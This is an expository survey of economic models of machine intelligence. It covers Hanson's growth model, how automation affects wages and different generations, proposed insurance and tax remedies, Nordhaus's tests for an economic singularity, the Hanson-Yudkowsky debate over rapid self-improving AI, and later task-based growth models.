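The people who are old when the machines improve receive a windfall, because they own all the machines and skills. Their lifetime wellbeing is 11.22, nearly double the previous level. The young lose half their wage, so they save half as much, and the next generation starts with far fewer machines and skilled workers. The young and every generation after them are worse off than if the machines had never improved.

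Output still settles a quarter above its original level. By the model's equations, later generations consume 60% less when young but nearly 60% more when old, because their savings earn about four times as much. The "misery" of the title therefore comes mostly in youth. The wage reaches its final level while the capital stock is still shrinking, so in this example the machines themselves cause most of the fall in wages, and the loss of capital mainly reduces output.

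The result depends on how easily machines replace the young. Sachs and Kotlikoff measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. Better machines lower the unskilled wage only if this elasticity exceeds a threshold, which is the elasticity between skilled labour and everything else divided by skilled labour's share of output. In their formula, that elasticity is 1 and the share is 0.4, so the threshold is 2.5. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity, so they always exceed it.

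*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017; first circulated in 2015) reaches a similar result with software. In its model, high-tech workers write code, and low-tech workers provide services such as counselling or music. If code starts to last longer, each new program is worth more, so programmers earn more and save more. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. Programmers' pay and saving then fall, and the capital stock shrinks even though the technology has improved.

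*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Imas) reports a simulation by other researchers in which people save a fifth of what they could. After an improvement in technology, national income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below where it began. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. When people save 85% instead, the same improvement makes them permanently better off. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) also finds that harm to later generations is more likely when saving is low. In some versions of its model, a small improvement in robots does harm in the long run but a large one does good.

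In Hanson's model, saving does not depend on wages, so this effect does not arise. Investors supply capital as long as it earns the interest rate they demand, and they can pay for new machines out of the earnings of old ones. The effect is also absent from Hoon's model, where savers live forever and keep accumulating capital even though robots have lowered the wage. Imas explains that in an economy like this, a shortage of capital corrects itself because high interest rates encourage saving. The young workers in the other models cannot increase their saving in this way because they have only a shrinking wage to save from.

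How much people leave to their children therefore matters a great deal. If human owners spend everything before they die, like the old generation in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, their children will start with only a wage that machines have already driven down. Bequests, pension funds and companies that reinvest their profits would all weaken this effect, which would also be slow. Imas notes that each period in *Robots Are Us* represents 30 to 40 years, which gives governments time to react. But on Hanson's growth path, output would double about twenty times in 30 years. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff still thinks the danger is real and applies the argument to generative AI.

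### Insurance, taxes and shared ownership

In 1994 Hanson advised readers to prepare by buying mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages for other assets. He later turned this into an insurance scheme in a post on Overcoming Bias. The scheme begins by precisely defining the event to insure against, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some fixed date.

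A seller takes a share in a global fund of stocks, bonds and property and splits it into two tickets. One becomes the whole share if machines take most jobs by a set date, and the other becomes the whole share if they don't. Suppose a share costs $100, investors put the chance of machines taking most jobs by then at 10%, and the fund would be worth about the same either way. The first ticket then costs about $10. A worker who spends $1,000 on these tickets gets $10,000 worth of the fund if machines take most jobs by the date, and nothing otherwise. Investors who buy the other tickets earn more than the fund's return if machines don't take most jobs by then. The fund share backs both tickets, so there is no insurer that could go bankrupt. The ticket prices also show how likely investors think the event is.

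Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk of loss would cost about $300 a year, but this would replace only one year's wages. Replacing the wage permanently would require a payout of $64,000 at 47% interest, costing about $640 a year, or $600,000 at 5%, costing about $6,000. The insurance is therefore cheap only if the job loss coincides with a boom that raises interest rates. Hanson also warned that regulations might prevent anyone from selling such insurance to workers. People who had no money to spare, or did not take the risk seriously, would remain uninsured.

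In his 2006 debate with Hanson, Hughes said he would welcome universal stock ownership if it reached everyone in rich and poor countries, but he preferred a basic income guarantee. He also cited Moravec, who had proposed extending Social Security, the American state pension, to everyone once robots took their jobs. Hanson's question about who counted as poor also applied to humans. They would have far higher incomes than ems, but many might be poorer relative to what they needed to survive.

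A tax also has to reach the people who gain. Hanson warns in his insurance post that a region's plan to tax some citizens to support the others could fail badly if the whole region lost out. He therefore wanted workers to hold global assets, and suggested that technology firms could buy tickets for their employees and cities could buy them for their residents.

Sachs and Kotlikoff proposed a one-off levy on the generation that receives the windfall. In their example, the government takes 0.25 of the 1.13 machines from the old, maintains them from one generation to the next, and gives the rest of their earnings to the young. The lucky generation's wellbeing falls from 11.22 to 10.48, still far above the original 5.76, and later generations reach about 16.4 instead of 4.58. The gain is so large because each unit invested in machines returns about twenty units a generation later. The levy comes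 as a surprise, since savers who expected it would have had a reason to buy fewer machines.

Benzell and colleagues found that trying to share the gains by forcing all code to be open source can make later generations even poorer. Programmers in their model earn part of their income by selling the rights to future use of their code, so free code reduces what they can save. Benzell and colleagues favour redistribution aimed at particular generations and types of worker. Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's, with shares that nobody can sell. If people could sell their shares, some would do so because of a bad decision, a scam or an emergency, and be left with neither a wage nor capital.

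## How economists and AI theorists received the work

Hanson announced his growth model on 30 September 1998 to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in how technology might transform human life. The first objections came within a day. One subscriber asked why he had assumed that thinking machines would be slaves, and doubted that they would put up with thousands of copies of themselves. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) answered that he had not assumed slavery and that his results were the same either way.

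Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a 19-year-old writer on AI, did not think the future in the model was probable. In a reply with the same title, he called it a "Weak Singularity" (Yudkowsky 1998). If it did come about, he expected such fast growth to shatter national economies and probably lead to wars that killed a significant fraction of mankind. Economists took much longer to respond.

### An unpublished paper

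Hanson never published the paper in a journal. His CV lists it as "other", meaning neither peer reviewed nor edited, and gives citation counts for each of his works as of April 2022. An earlier CV, attached to a 2015 research proposal in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, gives counts for a few of the same works.

| Work | Citations, 2015 | Citations, April 2022 | Increase |
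|---|---|---|---|
| *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* | 19 | 69 | 3.6-fold |
| *If Uploads Come First* | 43 | 78 | 1.8-fold |
| *Economics of the Singularity* | 41 | 86 | 2.1-fold |
| His most cited paper on prediction markets in the 2015 list | 293 | 557 | 1.9-fold |
| All his work | 2,720 | 5,244 | 1.9-fold |

The growth model received little more than one citation a year up to 2015 and about seven a year after that. Its citations grew much faster than those of Hanson's other work, so his growing reputation doesn't fully explain the rise. The most likely reason is that progress in deep learning led economists and AI researchers to look for models of machines that replace labour, and few existed. Even so, the paper accounted for only 1.3% of his citations in 2022.

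Nordhaus's 2017 draft on the economic singularity lists the paper in its references as an unpublished manuscript but never discusses it in the main text. Trammell and Korinek engaged with it far more closely, restating the model and working out what happens without land.

Funding was also scarce. Hanson wrote in his George Mason University proposal that nobody had intentionally funded his work on emulations, and that he knew of no one else inclined to do the follow-up he proposed. This was a three-year study, with a budget of about $265,000, of human-level AI built up gradually from ordinary software rather than from brain emulations. He first sent the proposal to the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy later gave him a grant for the study.

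### Cowen's verdict

*The Age of Em* got far more attention than the growth model. Hanson reports on his CV that the book was reviewed in the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and the Guardian, and sold more than 11,000 copies. It persuaded few economists that ems were coming.

Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's in the George Mason economics department, called the book stimulating and wonderful. When a reader asked if he thought it would come true, he said no. Cowen (2016), in *Do I think Robin Hanson's "Age of Em" actually will happen?*, gave three reasons, and admitted that all of them amounted to deferring to other people:

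- The neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned such a future, and the profession mostly did not think about it.
- Believers in ems claimed expertise in several fields around neuroscience, but this is no sign of being right unless they can convince the specialists. What he saw them sharing was an early love of science fiction.
- Market prices showed no trace of it. Investors who expected an em economy should already be pricing it into 100-year bonds, for example, or into the shares of energy companies.

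Hanson replied to the first point, in a passage Cowen quotes, that Cowen had spent too much time around media pundits if he expected to hear a buzz about things that might happen in the next few centuries. This seems fair, since few neuroscientists have a professional reason to discuss the distant future. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence about whether someone could eventually copy a brain. It is better evidence against ems arriving soon, because a technology a decade or two away would need large research programmes already under way.

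Cowen aimed his argument from prices at Hanson's own beliefs, because Hanson has long promoted betting markets as the best way to forecast. But bond prices are a poor guide to unlikely or distant events. When interest rates are 5%, payments after year 50 make up only about 9% of the present value of a 100-year bond that pays 5%. If investors saw a 10% chance that ems would arrive in year 50 and make the bond worthless, its price would be less than 1% lower, too little to distinguish from the other influences on bonds. If they saw an even chance of ems within 20 years, the price would be about 19% lower. Cowen's argument therefore shows that investors did not expect ems soon. Wescott (2016), in *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, a profile for the Chronicle of Higher Education, describes the book's premise as a technology about a century away, by which time the bond would have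 matured.

Cowen and Hanson may not have disagreed much about how likely ems were. In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson accepted that the scenario might not happen. He argued that if the future deserves a hundred books, any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one of them, and that ems met that threshold. Someone can hold that view and still answer "no" when asked whether ems will happen. Farrell, who agreed with Cowen's verdict in Washington Monthly, likewise valued the book for widening his sense of what futures were possible.

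### Other reviewers and colleagues

In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson searched the early reviews for mistakes that experts had found. The physicist Richard Jones had made the most direct attack on the technology. Engineers can copy software between computers because they designed computers to keep the program cleanly separate from the hardware. Jones argued that nothing in evolution would have produced this separation in brains, so an emulation would have to model the brain's development and changing connections down to the molecular level. Hanson replied that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in the brain, and that he would rather rely on those scientists than on a physicist's general scepticism. Jones's objection is better than Cowen's because it identifies something that could go wrong. If Jones is right, emulation would need far more computing power and far better scans,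 and might come very late or never. The growth model would be unaffected, since it works equally well with engineered AI.

The economist Peter St Onge accepted the premise of ems but doubted that their wages would be so low. Running an em would cost very little compared with keeping a person alive, and he did not think the value of human-like work would fall that far, however many workers there were. Hanson pointed out that for most of history before industrialization, an extra worker typically produced very little. Diminishing returns are a better reply, because the value of an extra worker can keep falling as long as land and other inputs grow more slowly than the workforce.

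The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, worried that the book was not weird enough, and feared that competition would produce ems who thought about nothing but their current task. Others were impressed but not convinced. Anders Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expected it to become a classic partly because it gave people so much to disagree with. Caplan, as quoted on Slate Star Codex, typically reacts to Hanson's research by first thinking "No way! Impossible!" and then thinking about it for years.

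Wescott attended one of the regular lunches of George Mason economists, where Hanson wondered aloud why academics did not take up his ideas. Caplan thought they would accept him if he did only one weird thing, but he had "seven or more weird things". John Nye said Hanson was so fond of generalisations that he often ignored details, which led to both good ideas and crazy ones. Hanson's own explanation is that academics crowd onto a few topics and reward work for being difficult rather than useful.

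Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT was more sympathetic. He told Wescott that plenty of theories, including string theory, are hard to test against evidence, and that economics needed more people like Hanson. But a growth model with machine labour predicts wages, capital and output, which statisticians measure every year. Around that time, a much better-known economist was using those figures to look for signs of a singularity.

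### Nordhaus's model

William Nordhaus of Yale, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, circulated the first draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015 and published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He asked whether computers could make growth accelerate without limit, and what economists should see in the data if this had begun.

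His answer turns on the elasticity of substitution between information (computers and software) and everything else. In the main model of the 2017 draft, output depends on two inputs:

Y = F(A·K, L)

K is information capital, A is its productivity, and L is labour, which stands in for all other inputs. People save a fixed fraction s of output and turn it into more capital. If A grows at a rate h, labour grows at a rate n, and capital receives a share c of income, then

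growth of Y = c · (h + s · Y/K) + (1 − c) · n

If the elasticity is below one, the share of their money that businesses spend on computers, c, falls towards zero as computers improve, and output eventually grows no faster than labour. If the elasticity is exactly one, c stays the same and growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above one, c rises towards 100% and labour drops out of the equation. Output is then almost proportional to A·K, so output per unit of capital, Y/K, rises at the rate h. Growth includes the term s·Y/K, so it keeps increasing for ever.

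Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran a simulation to check it. With a constant number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. With slower progress, this takes far longer.

### Six tests

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, which would speed up growth in consumption. American data on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 showed a slight tendency for that share to fall, which has slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. He then ran six tests on the production side, again for the United States.

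| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | Recent studies give 0.7 and 1.25; his own estimates range from below to above one |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
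| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Negative | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | It is rising, though the share of computer equipment has recently fallen |
| Official statistics are hiding rapid progress | Negative | No general speed-up in the industries that use computers |

The last test addresses a common Silicon Valley complaint that statisticians miss most of the benefits of new technology. If they underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline will seem to get more output from the same inputs, and its measured productivity will jump. Between 1987 and 2014, only the industry that makes computers and electronics had exceptional productivity growth, at 8% a year.

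Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He defined it as growth above 20% a year, which in his simulation comes when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the recent trend continued, the share would reach that level around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

The data stop in 2014 or 2015, before most of the investment in deep learning. They are good evidence that no such acceleration was under way by then, but much weaker evidence against Hanson's forecast, because his simplest model would have failed the same tests right up until machines took over the work. While people still do all the work in that model, the elasticity between computers and other inputs is exactly one, output grows steadily, and both capital's share of income and computers' share of the value of all capital are constant.

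Hanson's second model, in which machines take over jobs one after another, would give some warning because income would shift towards the owners of machines. But the shift could be quick. In Hanson's example, machines go from a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years, which a forecast extending a trend of half a percentage point a year would miss. Nordhaus expected a singularity to "flash warning signals" long in advance, giving people time to prepare. That is true in his simulation because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is only slightly above one.

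### Why wages soar in one model and collapse in the other

Workers do extremely well in Nordhaus's simulation. Their share of income falls towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are rising 200% a year. He compares them to people who get only the crumbs of a cake that has grown into a mountain.

With a constant elasticity σ, the wage in a competitive economy is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. When σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.8, so wages grow four-fifths as fast as output per worker. If labour starts with 60% of income, its share falls to 20% by the time output per worker has risen to 243 times its initial level and the wage to 81 times. The next table applies the formula to a hundredfold rise in output per worker.

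| Elasticity of substitution | Wage, relative to the start | Labour's share of income, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 times | 40% |
| 2 | 10 times | 10% |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 2.5% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | unchanged | 1% |

In Nordhaus's main case, workers always contribute something that machines can't fully replace, and that contribution becomes more valuable as machines multiply. Hanson's model adds machine labour to human labour, L = H + U, so a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a person and the last row applies.

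But perfect substitution by itself only stops wages from rising. In Nordhaus's two-input economy, the cost of a machine that can replace one worker would fall by about a tenth each year, but the return investors could get elsewhere would rise just as fast. The yearly cost of using the machine would therefore stay the same, and so would the wage. (Nordhaus remarks in passing that interest rates would fall to zero in such a future, which is hard to reconcile with an equation in which output per unit of capital keeps rising.) Wages collapse in Hanson's model because machine workers need other inputs that grow more slowly than they do. Each additional machine worker then adds less, the interest rate levels off, and wages fall with the price of computers.

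Nordhaus reached the same result when he divided labour into skilled and unskilled. In his model, if computers can perfectly replace only unskilled workers, the unskilled wage falls in proportion to the price of capital while the skilled wage rises sharply. His example is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once. Employers paid them a premium until adding machines arrived, and today there is almost no demand for them. He also considered the reverse case, in which computers replace doctors and professors and everyone ends up in the remaining unskilled jobs.

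The two economists agree about the theory but disagree about whether people will keep some kind of work that machines cannot do equally well. Past estimates of the elasticity can't settle this because they are based on machines that could do only some jobs. Nordhaus gives the example of aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite, so an elasticity measured during the first change would be a poor guide to the second.

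### Yudkowsky's case against an economy of copies

Most economists thought Hanson expected too much change, but Yudkowsky thought he expected too little, and of the wrong kind. By 2008 Yudkowsky was a researcher at the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Hanson both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued for several weeks that November and December. The institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

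Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, and thought it could happen fast. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. Many firms would build and rent out machine workers, copy each other's improvements and compete, so no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve its own system so quickly that it left everyone else behind, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He called this "foom". If he was right, most of Hanson's analysis would not apply, because it assumes competitive wages, which require many independent employers and workers.

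Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that science, writing and computers have helped people think without changing the basic design of the human brain. An AI that could rewrite its own program would improve its own basic design, and could set off the kind of intelligence explosion that Good had described.

He had published a simple version of the arithmetic in 1996. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are themselves programs that run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

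The calculation assumes that progress requires only thinking. If half of the original two years instead goes into building factories and running experiments that faster minds cannot speed up, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, but never less than one. Progress ends up only twice as fast. This is why Yudkowsky emphasised better software over better chips. A program can test a new version of itself without waiting for a factory, although it still has to wait for any experiment that uses a lot of computing time.

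Growth economists had already studied a similar loop. Nordhaus describes models in which people use part of their output to produce new knowledge. If A is knowledge, L is labour and r is the fraction of output that goes into research, a simple version is

new knowledge per year = (r · A · L)^q

growth of A = (r · L)^q · A^(q − 1)

If q is greater than one, knowledge grows faster the more of it there is, and growth eventually becomes infinite. Nordhaus reports that empirical economists have not taken this case seriously, because productivity growth has not been accelerating and the case seems to leave out diminishing returns to research. Yudkowsky would not accept this answer, because all of the evidence comes from human researchers, whose brains did not get better as knowledge accumulated.

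### What each side accepted as evidence

The two men spent much of the debate on how anyone could know such things. Hanson wanted to use concepts that scholars had already tested on a great deal of data, such as economists' findings about how innovations spread and how growth has changed in the past. He distrusted new concepts devised for one unprecedented event. One of his test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who demonstrated the mouse and on-screen editing in 1968. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The work was brilliant, but his team did not race ahead of the rest of the world, because the improvements it could make for itself were small compared with those it needed from others.

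Yudkowsky thought that comparisons with Engelbart's tools assumed what Hanson had to prove. The tools did not improve Engelbart's brain, so the self-improvement loop was weak. He preferred to ask what causes progress and whether those causes would still work in the same way, and he looked for evidence in biology as well as economics. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same general structure, yet humans went to the Moon. Natural selection produced the necessary changes in a few million years without foresight. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that modest improvements in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do.

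Hanson interpreted the same history differently. He attributed most of the human advantage to culture, the ability to copy what others have learned, which let knowledge build up across whole populations. By his estimates of growth modes, the human economy took more than 200,000 years to double while people lived by hunting. That is far faster than animal brains grew but too slow to call an explosion, and it fits his view that knowledge shared among many minds matters more than the design of any one mind.

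In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute more precise. He identified the main question as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking ability a mind gains by putting its existing ability into better hardware or algorithms. He discussed what human evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs might reveal about this return. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and state which past observations would have proved the curve wrong, though he did not claim to have measured the return himself.

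Hanson did something close to this in 1998 by publishing equations with numbers in them, although the fixed trends in his main model exclude Yudkowsky's mechanism. Even in the learning-by-doing variation, the gains come from the whole economy's experience, and no single project can keep them.

AI's development since 2008 has not clearly vindicated either Hanson or Yudkowsky. During their debate, Hanson defended Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, as a sensible route to machine intelligence. Systems that learn from data have since far outperformed it. But several companies have built such systems with fairly similar abilities, much as Hanson expected, and so far none has gained a large lead by improving its own AI.

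## Assumptions that later growth models kept

Economists who model advanced AI now use several of the assumptions in Hanson's growth model, but most of them found these assumptions elsewhere. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, an influential chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones that first circulated in 2017, builds on work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo and on a model of automation that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Hanson announced his own model that year and did not cite Zeira, so the two probably had similar ideas independently. However, Trammell and Korinek credit Hanson for two parts of the framework in their survey, which appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

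| Assumption | Hanson's form | Later form | Effect on growth and wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people within a task, and tasks complement each other | Every job earns a constant share of income | Income shifts towards tasks that machines cannot do (Aghion and colleagues; Korinek and Suh) | Automation raises output; wages rise, then can fall steeply |
| People can accumulate machine labour like capital | Output buys machine workers as well as factories | Owners choose between equipment and robots (Trammell and Korinek) | Growth rises severalfold; labour's share falls towards zero |
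| The wage depends on the machine that could do the same work | The wage follows the computer price | The wage equals the value of the computing a person saves (Restrepo) | Wages fall in Hanson's model but level off in Restrepo's |
| Work left to people slows growth | Human services keep 5% of output | A few essential tasks can hold back everything else (Aghion and colleagues) | Growth slows or even stops; wages rise |
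| Digital workers can multiply quickly | Machine labour grows 80% a year | The number depends on saving and the cost per worker (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Growth can pass 30% a year even if hardware prices stay constant |

### Replacement within tasks

In Hanson's second model, a person and a machine can replace each other in any job, but every job makes the others more valuable. Aghion and colleagues divide production into tasks in the same way:

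Y = A · (∫₀¹ X(i)^((σ − 1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ − 1))

X(i) is the amount of task i that people or machines do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Hanson's version corresponds to a σ of one, where each job always earns the same share of income. Aghion and colleagues set σ below one, so it is harder to make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. When machines make a task cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on the tasks that are still expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967.

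In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few things they do are scarce and essential. In Hanson's model, by contrast, people with 1% of the jobs earn 1% of the income from jobs. A σ below one therefore makes it easier to explain how labour's share could stay fairly stable through a century of automation. However, the simulation leaves out all other technological progress, and Aghion and colleagues concede that growth would generally not be steady if machines also got better at the tasks they already do.

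Korinek and Suh, who also cite Zeira and Acemoglu and Restrepo as their models, worked out when wages would fall in such an economy. Write b for the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K for the amount of capital and L for the number of workers. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as

K/L > b/(1 − b)

This condition means that each task machines do has more capital than each task left to people has workers. Once it fails, there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks. Some return to tasks that machines do, and everyone earns only what a unit of capital earns.

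Wages start to fall well before that point. The next table applies their formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage, relative to the start | Labour's share of income | Labour's share if σ is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 91% | 50% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 65% | 30% |
| 80% | 3.7 | 38% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11% | 10% |
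| 91% or more | 1 | 9% | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do 70% of tasks and falls back to its starting level at 91%. Korinek and Suh find that, with the same capital and a σ of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

Korinek and Suh's threshold is the same formula as Hanson's automation border when one person is worth one machine. In Hanson's model, the two sides of the formula are always equal because machines can do any job at some cost. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines cannot do the remaining tasks at any price, so labour can stay scarce as long as capital grows faster than machines acquire new abilities.

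They describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Their long-run formula, with the values from their simulations, gives wage growth of 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and is still 12% when they take over 12%. If they take over more than 18% a year, capital cannot keep up and wages fall to what capital earns. In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but machines never take over some tasks, and wages start to rise again around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

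*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, makes the same assumption. In its model, employers give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, and σ is 0.5. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the American economy is growing 15% a year, and labour's share of income has dropped from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive occupations, where machines have replaced people, are then 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher because machines have made that work more valuable. The paper does not assign a probability to this scenario.

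### Machine workers as capital

Hanson let people turn output into machine workers as readily as into factories. Trammell and Korinek express this with a single stock of capital, K, of which a fraction z is equipment and the rest is robots:

Y = A · (zK)^β · (L + R · (1 − z) · K)^(1 − β)

R is the number of robots that one unit of capital can buy, and each robot does one person's work. Trammell and Korinek write that Hanson's 2001 paper and a 2023 paper by Sasaki inspired this model. Owners start to build robots when

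K/L > (1/R) · β/(1 − β)

If equipment has a share of one-third, this happens once the average person works with equipment worth half as much as a robot. Growth then no longer depends on the number of humans.

The simplest version of the resulting growth formula appears in Coefficient Giving's *Catchup Growth Technical Note*, which cites Trammell and Korinek:

growth = s · q − δ

The economy grows at a yearly rate of sq − δ, where s is the fraction of output that people invest, q is the yearly output of one unit of machine capital, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If two dollars of machines produce a dollar of output a year, q is 0.5. If people invest 30% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy then grows 10% a year. If technology doubles q, growth rises to 25% a year. Aghion and colleagues derive an almost identical formula, in which growth keeps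 accelerating as technology improves.

Hanson avoided this acceleration by assuming diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek credit him and make the same assumption in their own model, where land has a small, constant share. They think a stricter limit is unlikely to matter soon, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Automating only research does much less in their central estimate. It raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, although growth could be much faster for a while as capital moves into research.

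They also describe how growth could be rapid without labour's share falling. If machines could build other machines but still needed people to help produce consumer goods, and labour had a constant share in those goods, consumption could grow fast and wages could keep pace. They set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one.

### Two wage equations

Hanson and Restrepo both conclude that a person will earn what it costs to have a machine do the same work, but they get different paths for wages. With p for the rate at which the computer price falls, Hanson's wage equation from 2001 is

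wage = (I + p) · P

Restrepo's equation from 2025 is

wage = v · c

In Restrepo's equation, c is the amount of computing needed to do a person's work, and v is the output the economy gets from one more unit of computing. Restrepo reasons that a person who does a job frees c units of computing, which would produce v · c of output elsewhere. If a worker can do several tasks, c is the computing needed for the task that takes a machine the most, because doing that task saves the most computing.

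In Hanson's equation, the wage halves whenever the computer price does, while in Restrepo's it settles at a constant level, however cheap and plentiful computing becomes. The equations differ in what happens when the economy adds machines. Hanson assumes that interest stays constant and that machines share land and other inputs that grow more slowly than the number of machines. In an earlier example, a machine priced at about $151,000 could replace someone earning $60,000 a year, at 5% interest. Two years later, the machine costs half as much. Under Hanson's assumptions, investors then keep adding machines until each earns only $30,000 a year, and the wage falls to the same figure.

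Restrepo assumes that production needs only computing and human skill, and that doubling both doubles output. Adding machines then doesn't reduce what each machine earns, so the machine still brings in $60,000 and the wage doesn't change. He does not model investment, but by Hanson's equation the interest rate would have to rise instead, to about 45% after two years and 124% after four. Better software doesn't necessarily lower the wage either, because if every task comes to need half as much computing, c halves but v doubles. A worker's pay falls only if machines improve faster at that worker's tasks than at other tasks.

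Trammell and Korinek's robot model lies between the two. Production needs equipment but no land, and equipment does not get cheaper relative to other goods. When robots get cheaper, owners move capital from equipment into robots, which leaves people with less equipment to work with. The next table assumes that the machines that replace people halve in price every two years. For the robot model, it also assumes that equipment has a one-third share and technology improves 1% a year.

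| Inputs besides people and the machines that replace them | Model | Path of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Restrepo | Constant |
| Equipment | Trammell and Korinek | Halves about every six and a half years |
| Equipment and land | Hanson | Halves every two years |

How far wages fall therefore depends on how much production relies on inputs that stay scarce as computers become cheap and plentiful. Land has a small share of income today, but even a small share can matter eventually. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy in which a fixed supply of minerals has a 10% share and machines take over tasks at a slow, steady rate. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. If production did not need the minerals, wages would rise for ever.

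Restrepo also proves that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before AI. A small group could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, this move cannot raise total output, so they must already earn at least as much outside the zone. As Restrepo acknowledges, the proof fails if production also requires something finite, such as land, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects the resulting loss to be limited, since AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even in the worst case, wages and rents together would not fall, though workers who own no land could be worse off.

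Restrepo does not cite Hanson and seems to have reached his result independently. He starts from the economics of tasks and takes his figures for the brain's computing power partly from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. He also considers what happens if computing is already plentiful when someone works out how to automate the last task a group of workers can do. Their wage then drops abruptly to the cost of the computing, a problem that does not arise when machines become competitive only gradually.

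The results in this comparison assume that machines eventually replace people perfectly. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, if land receives 5% of income, wages rise despite the scarcity of land as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. If land and other scarce inputs had Hanson's 23% share, the limit would be about 4.3.

### Work that stays with people

In Hanson's variant with protected human services, those services always account for 5% of output, so they slow growth but don't stop it. Aghion and colleagues apply Baumol's idea and find a stricter limit. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one and people must do even a few of them, the supply of human labour eventually limits output, however many machines there are.

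Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how high that limit is. Suppose machines do all but a fraction f of tasks at almost no cost, and everyone moves into the tasks that are left. Output can then rise by at most a factor of

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

If people still do 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output can rise at most a hundredfold. With Hanson's 5%, the limit is 400-fold, which his economy would reach in about 19 years at its 31% growth rate. Even if tasks could not replace each other at all, output could still rise twentyfold. A small amount of essential human work would therefore affect the eventual level of output much more than early growth.

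Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their others for rapid growth. Nobody knows how large f would be, and the increase could take many decades. The calculation also assumes almost unlimited machine labour, but they estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

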